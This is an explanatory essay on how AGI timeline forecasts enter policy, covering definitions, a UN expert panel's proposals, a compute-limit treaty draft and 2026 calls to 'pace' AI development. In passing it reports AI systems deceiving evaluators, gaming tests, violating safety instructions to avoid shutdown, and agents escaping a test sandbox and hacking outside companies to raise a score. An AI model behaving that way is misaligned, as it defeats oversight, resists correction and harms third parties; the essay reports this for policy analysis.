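# Timeline assumptions about artificial general intelligence in development and governance policy

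## What AGI timelines are and how they enter policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will exist. Politicians and officials now use these forecasts in arguments about budgets, treaties and aid. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, recalled in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) that when the EU negotiated its current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said that the Commission now expected this "already next year" and that the next budget should therefore leave more money free for surprises.

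Whether an argument like this holds depends first on what is being forecast, and the definitions of terms like "AGI" are much less settled than the forecast dates suggest.

### Narrow, general, superintelligent

Policy texts commonly sort AI into three successive stages: narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as reading scans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, writes in *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* that AGI could lead to superintelligence, especially if AI systems take over AI research.

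The models that most people now use fit none of these stages. A large language model such as ChatGPT can translate a contract, write code and explain a diagnosis without being rebuilt for each job, so it is usually called general-purpose AI rather than narrow AI. It can also fail at things an ordinary office worker manages, which is a reason not to call it AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, allows that this unevenness may last, with AI exceptional in some fields and struggling in others.

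Several researchers have tried to divide AGI into more levels. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, graded performance in steps but classed generality only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought this two-way split too crude, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and proposed five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) lists three kinds of general-purpose AI that people already call AGI in a weak, partial or full sense. The weak kind works at average human level. The partial kind does most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy, and Aguirre thought that o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, might qualify in mathematics and programming with the right tools.

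The statement that AI is moving from narrow to general can be true and still be of little use to a policymaker, because "general" has two meanings. AI had become general-purpose by 2023, but whether it has become AGI is still disputed. A writer who switches from one meaning to the other turns an observation into a forecast, usually without noticing. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems short of AGI on any definition could still pose serious risks in cybersecurity and biological research, so a government that waits for AGI may act too late.

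The distinction between AGI and superintelligence has been just as loose. When the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, held a workshop on AGI dates in San Francisco in 2017, the organisers initially defined AGI using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and some participants objected. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that estimates ranged from 0 to 80 years. The estimates of 0 came from definitions under which human civilisation is already a superintelligence or some primitive AGI already exists.

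### Four definitions of AGI

Morris and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war. Gubrud thought that AGI and molecular manufacturing might arrive in the first few decades of the 21st century, that both would make a military stand-off between equals unstable, and that the world would ultimately need "an integrated international security system". The term thus entered the literature in an argument that used a forecast of AGI's arrival to support creating an international institution.

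In 2018, OpenAI's charter defined AGI in economic terms. Google DeepMind researchers later proposed a grid that rates systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold, and METR defined AGI as roughly the ability to replace skilled staff.

| Definition | Range of tasks | Standard | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that needs human intelligence | Usable where a human would otherwise be necessary | Rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed |
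| OpenAI, 2018 | "Most economically valuable work" | Better than humans | High autonomy |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Five levels, from "Emerging" (about an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone) | None: a demonstration is enough |
| METR | The vast majority of non-physical work | Expert | Includes complex projects lasting months |

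These definitions differ in more than strictness. Gubrud's comparison with the brain concerns how a system works internally. Morris and colleagues reject that criterion because language models became useful without learning as people do. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which humans or which work it means, or whether physical labour counts. The DeepMind grid applies the term "AGI" to systems of very different strength. Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI", at the median of skilled adults on most tasks, closest to most older definitions, but they match OpenAI's threshold with "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI progress and still give AGI dates years apart, because one has the median worker in mind and the other has nearly the best.

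When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a reasoning test on which the model scored 99.9%, made no such claim. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), compares that score with others: 97.6% on very hard mathematics, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on a test that resembles office routine. The model scored 99.9% on a test setup that OpenAI had supplied for it, and 62.7% on the standard setup.

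Astra is AGI almost by default on the DeepMind grid, which already counted the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", and the only question is how high it ranks. OpenAI's own charter requires superiority at most economically valuable work, and *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), which reviewed the public evidence the day after the launch, did not find it. METR's definition is even harder to meet because it covers months-long projects at expert level, and Astra's professional and office scores seem well short of "the vast majority" of non-physical work.

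OpenAI has not settled what counts as AGI. Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that it no longer worked as a contractual trigger, as it had in an earlier agreement with Microsoft. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) takes this as an admission that AGI is now a marketing term. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define it.

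Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried the same exercise more systematically, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. It failed under three others, and the result for the economic family was undecided for lack of evidence on labour substitution. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. Aguilera Briones still seems right that whoever sets the definition also determines when a regulation or contract clause takes effect, and that most governments import their definitions along with the technology. Aguilera Briones wants states to have institutions that can contest and revise these imported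 definitions.

### Three dates that policy texts merge

Even with an agreed definition, "when AGI arrives" can mean three different dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a system with the capability first exists (probably inside the company that made it), the date when people widely use it, and the date when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

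The gap between capability and social change has sometimes been long. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Very capable AI might shorten the gap further by helping with its own adoption, though nobody has yet observed this on the scale that matters. The spread of a technology into actual use is called diffusion, and its speed is among the main disagreements in the debate.

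Some definitions of AGI imply one of the three dates. Morris and colleagues define it by a system's potential rather than its deployment, since law or public opinion may keep a capable system out of use for years. METR mentions rival definitions that require $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%, under which AGI cannot arrive until a great many people are paying for it.

Different policies also depend on different dates. A model that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous before anyone sells it, so Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to capability. Labour and education policy can follow observed changes in the economy, which leave more time to adjust. A health ministry in a low-income country may need to plan around the date when the system works locally at a price the ministry can afford.

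### What a single year leaves out

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates. If F(t) is the probability that AGI exists by year t, the median is the year when F(t) reaches one half. Speeches usually cite only the median. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for digital technologies, cites a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 researchers with a median of 2047 for machines at about this level and a 25% chance by the early 2030s. Aguilera Briones cites a 10% chance by 2027 from the same line of surveys. Someone who hears only "2047" does not learn that the survey gave a one-in-four chance of such machines some fifteen years sooner, or that half the probability falls after 2047 or on their never being built.

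This matters because institutions take time to build. Lead time is the number of years from starting to build an institution or agreement until it works. If governments start in year s and the lead time is L years, the probability that AGI arrives before the institution is ready is F(s + L). On the survey's figures, a body that states began to build in 2026 and finished six years later would have about a 25% chance of being ready only after AGI arrived. The survey is too old for that result to carry much weight, but the same calculation applies to any forecast. People who think AGI is likely within about five years are said to have short timelines, and those who expect it to take more than fifteen have long ones. The survey's median places it with the long timelines, but its figures still give a reason to hurry to anyone who finds a one-in-four chance of being late unacceptable.

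OpenAI's charter contains a commitment of this form. The company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as the condition. This condition is a statement about F, and somebody has to estimate it. The clause does not name a trigger in the stricter sense, which is an observable event that the parties agree on in advance as the signal to act.

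The participants in the 2017 workshop had already concluded that a broad distribution is more useful than one consensus date where experts differ widely. According to Duettmann, they also worried that officials who treat a date as fixed may become fatalistic about something they could influence, a concern policy texts mention less often. Research funding, coordination between states and political events all affect when AGI arrives, so a predicted date is partly a forecast of what governments will do.

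### The parts of a timeline argument

An argument from a timeline to a policy has five parts: a definition of the AI in question, a date or distribution of dates for its arrival, an expected effect, a lead time and a recommendation. Authors often leave one or two of these unstated. There is some evidence that the assumptions matter in practice. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy advice in 2024 wargames varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

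Von der Leyen's speech contains each of these elements. She defines the milestone as AI that approaches human reasoning, without giving a test for it, and expects it in 2026. The expected effect is that nobody can foresee where innovation will have led by the end of the next EU budget. The lead time is the EU's own, because it commits 90% of its budget at the outset and its investments take years to be implemented. She recommends making more of the budget flexible than the present share of under 4%.

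Critics challenged the date. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind it and waited about three months. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited the scientific literature, its own services' professional knowledge, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. More than 70 scientists then asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, as RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The letter had over 200 signatures by the time Shrishak and Birhane published *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). The complaint about sources is fair, since three of the four people named run companies that profit from the expectation. But it weakens the recommendation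 less, because a flexible budget makes sense if forecasts can move by 25 years between one budget and the next, and von der Leyen also cited floods and storms in support of it. Her argument would have depended entirely on the date if she had proposed, for example, to retrain half the civil service by 2026.

Other policy arguments call for urgent action without predicting when AGI will arrive. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states in November 2026 to agree on a framework within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that AI was changing economies and security faster than institutions could adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is a claim about how much time institutions need to adapt.

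Three kinds of institution recur in these debates. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can create new bodies and recommend action but cannot normally bind its members. Its former presidents make up the Council of Presidents, to which experts addressed a 2025 report on AGI. The Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. According to Guterres, the panel is meant to give all countries the same evidence to work from, while a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives each of them a voice. Development agencies, such as the UN Development Programme, the World Bank and national aid ministries, finance and advise on programmes in poorer countries, often over periods longer than the shortest AGI timelines.

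## The case for building UN institutions before AGI arrives

In May 2025, nine experts advised the former presidents of the UN General Assembly that AGI could arrive before the end of the decade, and that the UN should start building institutions for it at once. Their report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, proposes a treaty and perhaps a new agency. The accuracy of the date matters far more for these proposals than it did for von der Leyen, who used an early date to ask for a more flexible budget.

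### Who wrote the report, and for whom

The Council of former General Assembly presidents dates from 1992 and meets once a year to discuss how it can help the UN and the Assembly's current president. In *Governance of the transition to AGI*, the futurist David Wood, writing as dw2 (2025), likens it to Britain's House of Lords. The comparison overstates the Council's power, because the Lords can delay a bill, while the Council can't pass an Assembly resolution or oblige any member state to do anything.

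Some of the press reported the panel's warning as the UN's own. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* opened with the words "The United Nations has warned", and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* attributed a "cautionary statement" to the UN. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel had only submitted its report to the Assembly's president and hoped that briefings for member states would follow.

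The Council called for the panel at its 2024 meeting in Seoul and asked Jerome Glenn to form and chair it. Glenn heads the Millennium Project, a non-profit network for futures research. The members included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists to warn about AI escaping human control; Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who now funds work on AGI safety. All nine served in a personal capacity.

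In its terms of reference, the Council instructed the panel to stress urgency and to concentrate on AGI rather than present-day AI. The terms also already described a special Assembly session as probably the fastest and cheapest way to start a global conversation. The main proposals were even older. Four months before the panel began meeting, The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), with 230 signatories, had called for a special session, a convention and eventually an agency. The report is therefore advocacy by well-informed people rather than an inquiry into whether the matter is urgent, and its argument has to be judged on its merits.

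### The argument step by step

The panel's reasoning has five steps.

1. AGI could exist within this decade, and several governments and companies could have it.
2. These developers are racing each other, so they put capability ahead of safety.
3. Some consequences of unsafe AGI would be permanent, above all a loss of human control.
4. The harm would cross borders, so national rules are not enough, and only the UN seems well placed to bring every country into the process.
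5. International governance takes years to set up, so the work must start now.

In the notation introduced earlier, the panel claims that F(s + L), the chance that AGI arrives before the institutions are ready, is too high to accept. It gives no numerical estimate of F or L.

The premise about AGI uses only the word "could", so someone who gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 can accept all five steps. The argument depends mostly on irreversibility. States that build an observatory ten years too early waste some money, but if they build it a year too late, they may not get a second attempt. A forecast that put AGI several years later would make the matter less urgent but wouldn't refute the argument.

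The case for a UN process has two weak points. First, the panel assumes that UN institutions would make AGI safer, although the governments and companies in the race could stay outside a convention, or join and ignore it. Second, a short timeline is also an argument against the UN route, because the sooner AGI arrives, the more likely it is that even a treaty begun now will be late. The same reasoning then favours whatever a few governments can agree on in a year or two. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) reports that Glenn has since spoken of quiet moves towards a regulatory agreement between the United States and China alone. The case for a UN process is strongest if AGI is near enough to worry about but far enough away for diplomacy to finish first.

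### Six outcomes and a promise

The panel names six outcomes that it wants the UN to prevent.

| Outcome | What the panel fears | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible consequences | Self-improving AI, built into infrastructure, becomes uncontrollable, with no way back to human oversight | The AI itself |
| Weapons of mass destruction | States or non-state groups build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; swarms of autonomous weapons become a new category | Misuse |
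| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Large cyberattacks hit energy, finance, transport, communications and healthcare | Mostly misuse |
| Concentrated power, inequality and instability | A few countries, companies or elites monopolise AGI; mass unemployment, weaker democracy and possibly war follow | Who owns AGI |
| Existential risks | AGI causes mass harm, or seeks power and overpowers people | Misuse or the AI itself |
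| Loss of future benefits | Humanity misses cures, better education, an end to poverty and progress on climate change | Lack of governance |

The panel distinguishes present AI, whose dangers come mostly from misuse, from AGI, which might make and carry out harmful plans by itself. Either could cause several of the outcomes. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that non-experts could already use the most advanced systems to launch cyberattacks, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). A government worried about attacks on its power grid therefore has no obvious reason to handle the problem in a body devoted to AGI.

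Loss of control is the part of the argument that depends most on future systems. The panel cites laboratory tests in which AI models deceived people or recognised that they were being evaluated. A year later, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a 40-member UN panel, accepted similar evidence. It states that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. This evidence doesn't show that AGI will escape control, but it is enough to support an argument that requires only a serious possibility.

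The panel included the last outcome on the list because it wants more than restrictions on AGI. It suggests that AGI could speed up discoveries in public health, raise productivity and contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health, education and other matters that UN members set for 2030. The prospect of such benefits matters to the governments whose support a special session would need. At the June 2026 briefing, the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, asked mainly about access to technology, financing and the AI divide.

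If AGI appeared in 2029, though, clinics and schools would have about a year to use it before the goals fell due. The panel does not estimate how much AGI would contribute or specify which goals it would advance. Its claim makes more sense for the decades after 2030, when the distribution of benefits matters more than whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2034.

### The four proposals

The panel wants a special session of the UN General Assembly to consider four measures. One is a Global AGI Observatory, which would track research and give member states early warnings. It would draw on the UN's scientific panel and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready countries are for AI.

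An international system would certify "secure and trustworthy" AGI. The panel doesn't describe this system. The paragraph under that heading repeats the report's general statement of purpose, apparently by mistake, both in the English text that dw2 quotes and in the Dutch translation. Glenn's *Quick review for the Council of Presidents* (2026), a set of slides, says the system would identify best practices and verify that an AGI is aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive.

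A UN framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves details to later protocols, would sort AGI into tiers of risk. States would respond in proportion to the risk, with measures ranging from technical standards and licences to joint research facilities for the riskiest systems. The convention would also set red lines for developers. The panel also asks for a feasibility study on a UN agency, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but concedes that AGI is far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

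Some of these measures depend much more than others on when AGI arrives. An observatory would be useful whether AGI came in 2029 or 2049, and a feasibility study costs little. Certification is harder to defend as something to build now because, according to the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel, leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. A deceptive system could therefore pass the tests on which a certificate of non-deceptive behaviour would be based. The convention would need a definition of AGI, and the Council itself acknowledged in the terms of reference that no universally accepted one exists. Tiers based on specific capabilities might avoid this problem, but the treaty would then hardly need to mention AGI.

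### What "within this decade" rests on

The panel supports its date in three places. In the summary, it writes that industry leaders and experts expect AGI could emerge within this decade, and the footnote cites only Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. This METR study measured the length of software tasks that AI can complete and extrapolated the trend to month-long tasks within five years. It is reasonable evidence of fast progress, but it is the wrong source for the panel's sentence because it does not report the opinions of industry leaders. Software is also only part of what an AGI would have to master.

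Public statements would have supported that sentence better, but not all of them pointed to this decade. NDTV's article on the panel's warning noted that in February 2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI to start emerging in the next five or ten years. Most of that range falls after 2030.

In the introduction, the panel acknowledges disagreement about when AGI will arrive but reports that all nine of its members believe it might well do so within the decade. Their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider field believes, because Glenn formed the panel from people who already worked on AGI, and Tallinn and José Jaime Villalobos both have ties to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The judgement of Bengio and Russell deserves weight. But the panel doesn't give a probability for "might well", so a reader can't tell whether the nine would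 have agreed on 20% or on 70%.

The terms of reference contain the boldest version, that many AGI experts believe AGI "could be achieved within 1-5 years", but name none of these experts. The Council agreed on this wording before the panel existed, so the timeline is an assumption the panel was given rather than one of its findings. The terms of reference also apply the timeline to an AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems, while the panel's definition of AGI requires only human-level performance at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet the panel's definition without ever editing its code.

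The Korean version of the summary puts AGI's arrival "within this century", presumably a mistranslation. That date would leave very little urgency to build the institutions.

None of this makes the panel's date wrong. Even in the 2023 survey of researchers, which had a late median, respondents gave early dates enough probability to support the claim that AGI "could" arrive by then. The panel could have cited better evidence than it did.

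Glenn's own dates have since varied. In *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Glenn wrote that humanity would face an intelligence greater than its own, "possibly within five to ten years". The Club of Rome, a think tank concerned with long-term global problems, published the article as Glenn's view, not its own. Counted from November 2025, that range is 2030 to 2035, which barely overlaps with the panel's. Glenn may have meant a more capable system than AGI, since an intelligence greater than humanity's sounds closer to superintelligence, but the article uses the date to call for action on AGI.

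Four months later the Club's leaders and others, including Glenn, sent the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*. It had more than thirty signatories, many of them from sustainability and futures research, according to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). They wrote that the journal *Nature* had already announced early forms of AGI, although *Nature* publishes other people's arguments. They also wrote that more advanced forms were "most likely to be achieved within this decade". This is a stronger claim than the panel's "could", and the letter cites no forecast to support the change.

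| Document | Milestone | Stated window | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference, 2024 | AI that learns, edits its code and acts autonomously | "1-5 years" | About 2025 to 2029 |
| Panel report, May 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks | "Within this decade" | By about 2030 |
| Glenn's article, November 2025 | An intelligence greater than humanity's | "Five to ten years" | 2030 to 2035 |
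| Open letter, March 2026 | More advanced forms of AGI | "Within this decade" | By about 2030 |
| Glenn's slides, May 2026 | AGI that rewrites its own code and improves itself | "2-5 years" | 2028 to 2031 |

The slides of May 2026 split AGI into three stages. "Early AGI" has almost the same definition the panel used in its summary a year earlier, and Glenn adds that some people think AGI has already been achieved by this definition. The urgent concern is now "mid AGI", which improves itself and might be impossible to turn off without regulation. This may well be the better milestone, since a system that rewrites itself is harder to govern than one that only does office work well. But if the deadline moves to the next milestone whenever the last one is reached, no event can show that the forecast was wrong. Officials who have heard "within five years" since 2024 may stop listening, even when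 the forecast is correct.

### The Millennium Project's study

The Council's request to Glenn grew out of a Millennium Project study of the transition from narrow AI to AGI. The Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes the study's three phases. In the first, the Project gathered the views of 55 "AGI leaders" in the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia on 22 questions. Glenn's article for the Club of Rome names Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among them. The Project writes that it "collected" these views, so it is unclear how many of the 55 were interviewed. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute paid for this phase, according to the Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2025).

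The Project then ran a real-time Delphi survey, a questionnaire that stays open for weeks while participants see one another's answers and revise their own as new arguments come in. The Project counts 335 participants from 65 countries, though Glenn's article gives 47. They assessed about 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance. The highest-rated model was a multi-stakeholder system that combines people and AI, according to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*. The panel's four proposals give AI no part in governing, so they don't simply follow from the survey.

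For the last phase, five authors each wrote a scenario up to 2035, with outcomes ranging from failure to success. Glenn and Mariana Todorova, who both sat on the panel, each wrote one, as did Wood.

The Project describes the Delphi participants as futurists, diplomats, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and AGI experts. In its accounts of the study, it doesn't explain how it found them or how many people declined. With more than 70 branches around the world, it probably drew on its own contacts, and people who agree to rate 40 regulations for AGI are likely to believe already that AGI is coming and needs regulating.

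This hardly matters for some purposes, such as collecting options that a small committee would have missed, showing which ones appeal to interested people in many countries, and bringing out the reasons. But the survey can't show how likely AGI is by 2030, because its questions assume the transition will happen and ask how to manage it. It also can't show that the top-rated model would work. Agreement at the end of a Delphi may mean that good arguments persuaded people, or only that they moved towards the majority they could see on the screen. Scenarios are even weaker evidence, since a vivid story shows only that an outcome is conceivable. The study therefore gives some support to the panel's recommendations but doesn't support its date for AGI.

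### One UN process or two

Someone who accepts the date can still ask why AGI needs its own UN process. An advisory body to the Secretary-General had already published a plan for governing AI (*UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024). The General Assembly then created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in a single resolution (*General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Each further process needs money, experts and delegates, and a small country's mission has few people to send.

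Governments already worry about overlap among UN bodies. At the June 2026 briefing, the Group of 77 and China asked for coherence with existing UN initiatives and no duplication, Switzerland and the United Kingdom made similar points, and Brazil warned against fragmentation. These comments were about the scientific panel, not Glenn's proposals, but states with such concerns are unlikely to welcome an observatory, a convention and an agency as well.

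Glenn's panel replies that the existing work deals with current AI systems. The Council had told the panel not to duplicate the efforts of UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and others, which it said focused on narrower forms of AI. In his article, Glenn lists two UN resolutions on AI, three Security Council sessions, the Council of Europe's treaty and the laws of the EU and China, and says that none of them addresses AGI. Glenn's panel also presents its ideas as additions to UN work, with the observatory supporting the scientific panel and the special session helping fulfil an existing commitment to a global dialogue.

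The reply is only partly right. Glenn counts generative AI as narrow and places general-purpose AI in a grey area, which makes nearly all existing policy seem to concern narrow AI. The preliminary report of July 2026, however, is mainly about general-purpose systems and warns of catastrophic outcomes. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), quotes the scientific panel's warning that AI could cause such harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". But the preliminary report concentrates on systems already in use and offers governments little advice on preparing for AGI, which its introduction mentions only as one of several labels people have given AI over time.

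Glenn had tried to change that from inside. Glenn's *Mini Trip Report* (2025) describes a dinner that September at which the Council and the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock, discussed giving the scientific panel a working group on AGI. The open letter of March 2026 asked for the same thing. The panel's members instead formed seven groups, on the science of AI; its uses in society; economics; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and management and reliability.

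"There is unfortunately no AGI working group in the UN AI Panel", Bengio said in a statement reproduced in Glenn's slides. Bengio co-chairs the scientific panel and had sat on Glenn's panel. One group does look at misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. According to Bengio, most members worry more about current harms, inequality, concentrated power, human rights and the environment. Bengio also said that resistance to more hypothetical risks came from ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry. Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow, but the published text covers both.

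The outcome suggests that the existing panel can deal with the central risk without adopting the term AGI, but it also shows the limits of doing so. Bengio told the Assembly that the report treats self-improving AI "very briefly" and that the subject deserves more. He also said the world's collective blind spot is failing to appreciate the different directions the technology might take. A working group or a thematic brief on those scenarios would fill much of the gap with few resources, and governments could ask for one without first agreeing on whether AGI is near. A separate convention would require them to settle that question, or at least to act as if they had. When Glenn briefed the Council in May 2026, the working group and the special session were both still on the list of things to request.

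## Short timelines as a reason for limits, and as a reason to stay ahead

Glenn's panel assumed that if AGI is near, the world needs international rules for it. Others accept much the same timeline and conclude that their own country should build it first. Some hold both views. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies should slow down, but he opposes a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

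### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They think a 10% chance of human extinction is enough to justify a halt, because governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who doubts that AI could escape control might still support a halt, since it would also delay mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful systems.

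The central rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the rule would ban training new models on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

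Inspectors can look for the chips used in training, even though they can't count arithmetic operations from outside a building. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips through supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Members would then track new chips as they were produced, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to the places where they run. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

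Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. They would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the weakest part of the plan, because research that can be done in a notebook is harder to detect than chips that are made in factories and draw power. The fixed limit would also become less effective as algorithms improve. A model trained at 10^24 FLOP when the treaty took effect might be much more capable than one trained at that scale today.

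The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council and would bring in other states, with sanctions if necessary. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this doesn't exist, and propose stages that build up to the full agreement. They think a halt by fewer countries would soon fail. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

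### Slowing down without stopping

Most of the 2026 proposals from AI companies are milder and use the term "pacing" for their aim. On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes as a single sentence. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Notebookcheck counted more than 1,290 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

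A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the episode rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said afterwards that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

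The letter could attract so many people because they didn't have to agree on when AI should be slowed down. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who thinks it necessary now can sign, and so can someone who expects it in ten years. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

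In September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons to slow down immediately. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the OpenAI incident. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

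The plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The second essay outlines a US law based on part of this plan. According to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to accept embedded evaluators and assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a release or a training run, and a company could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

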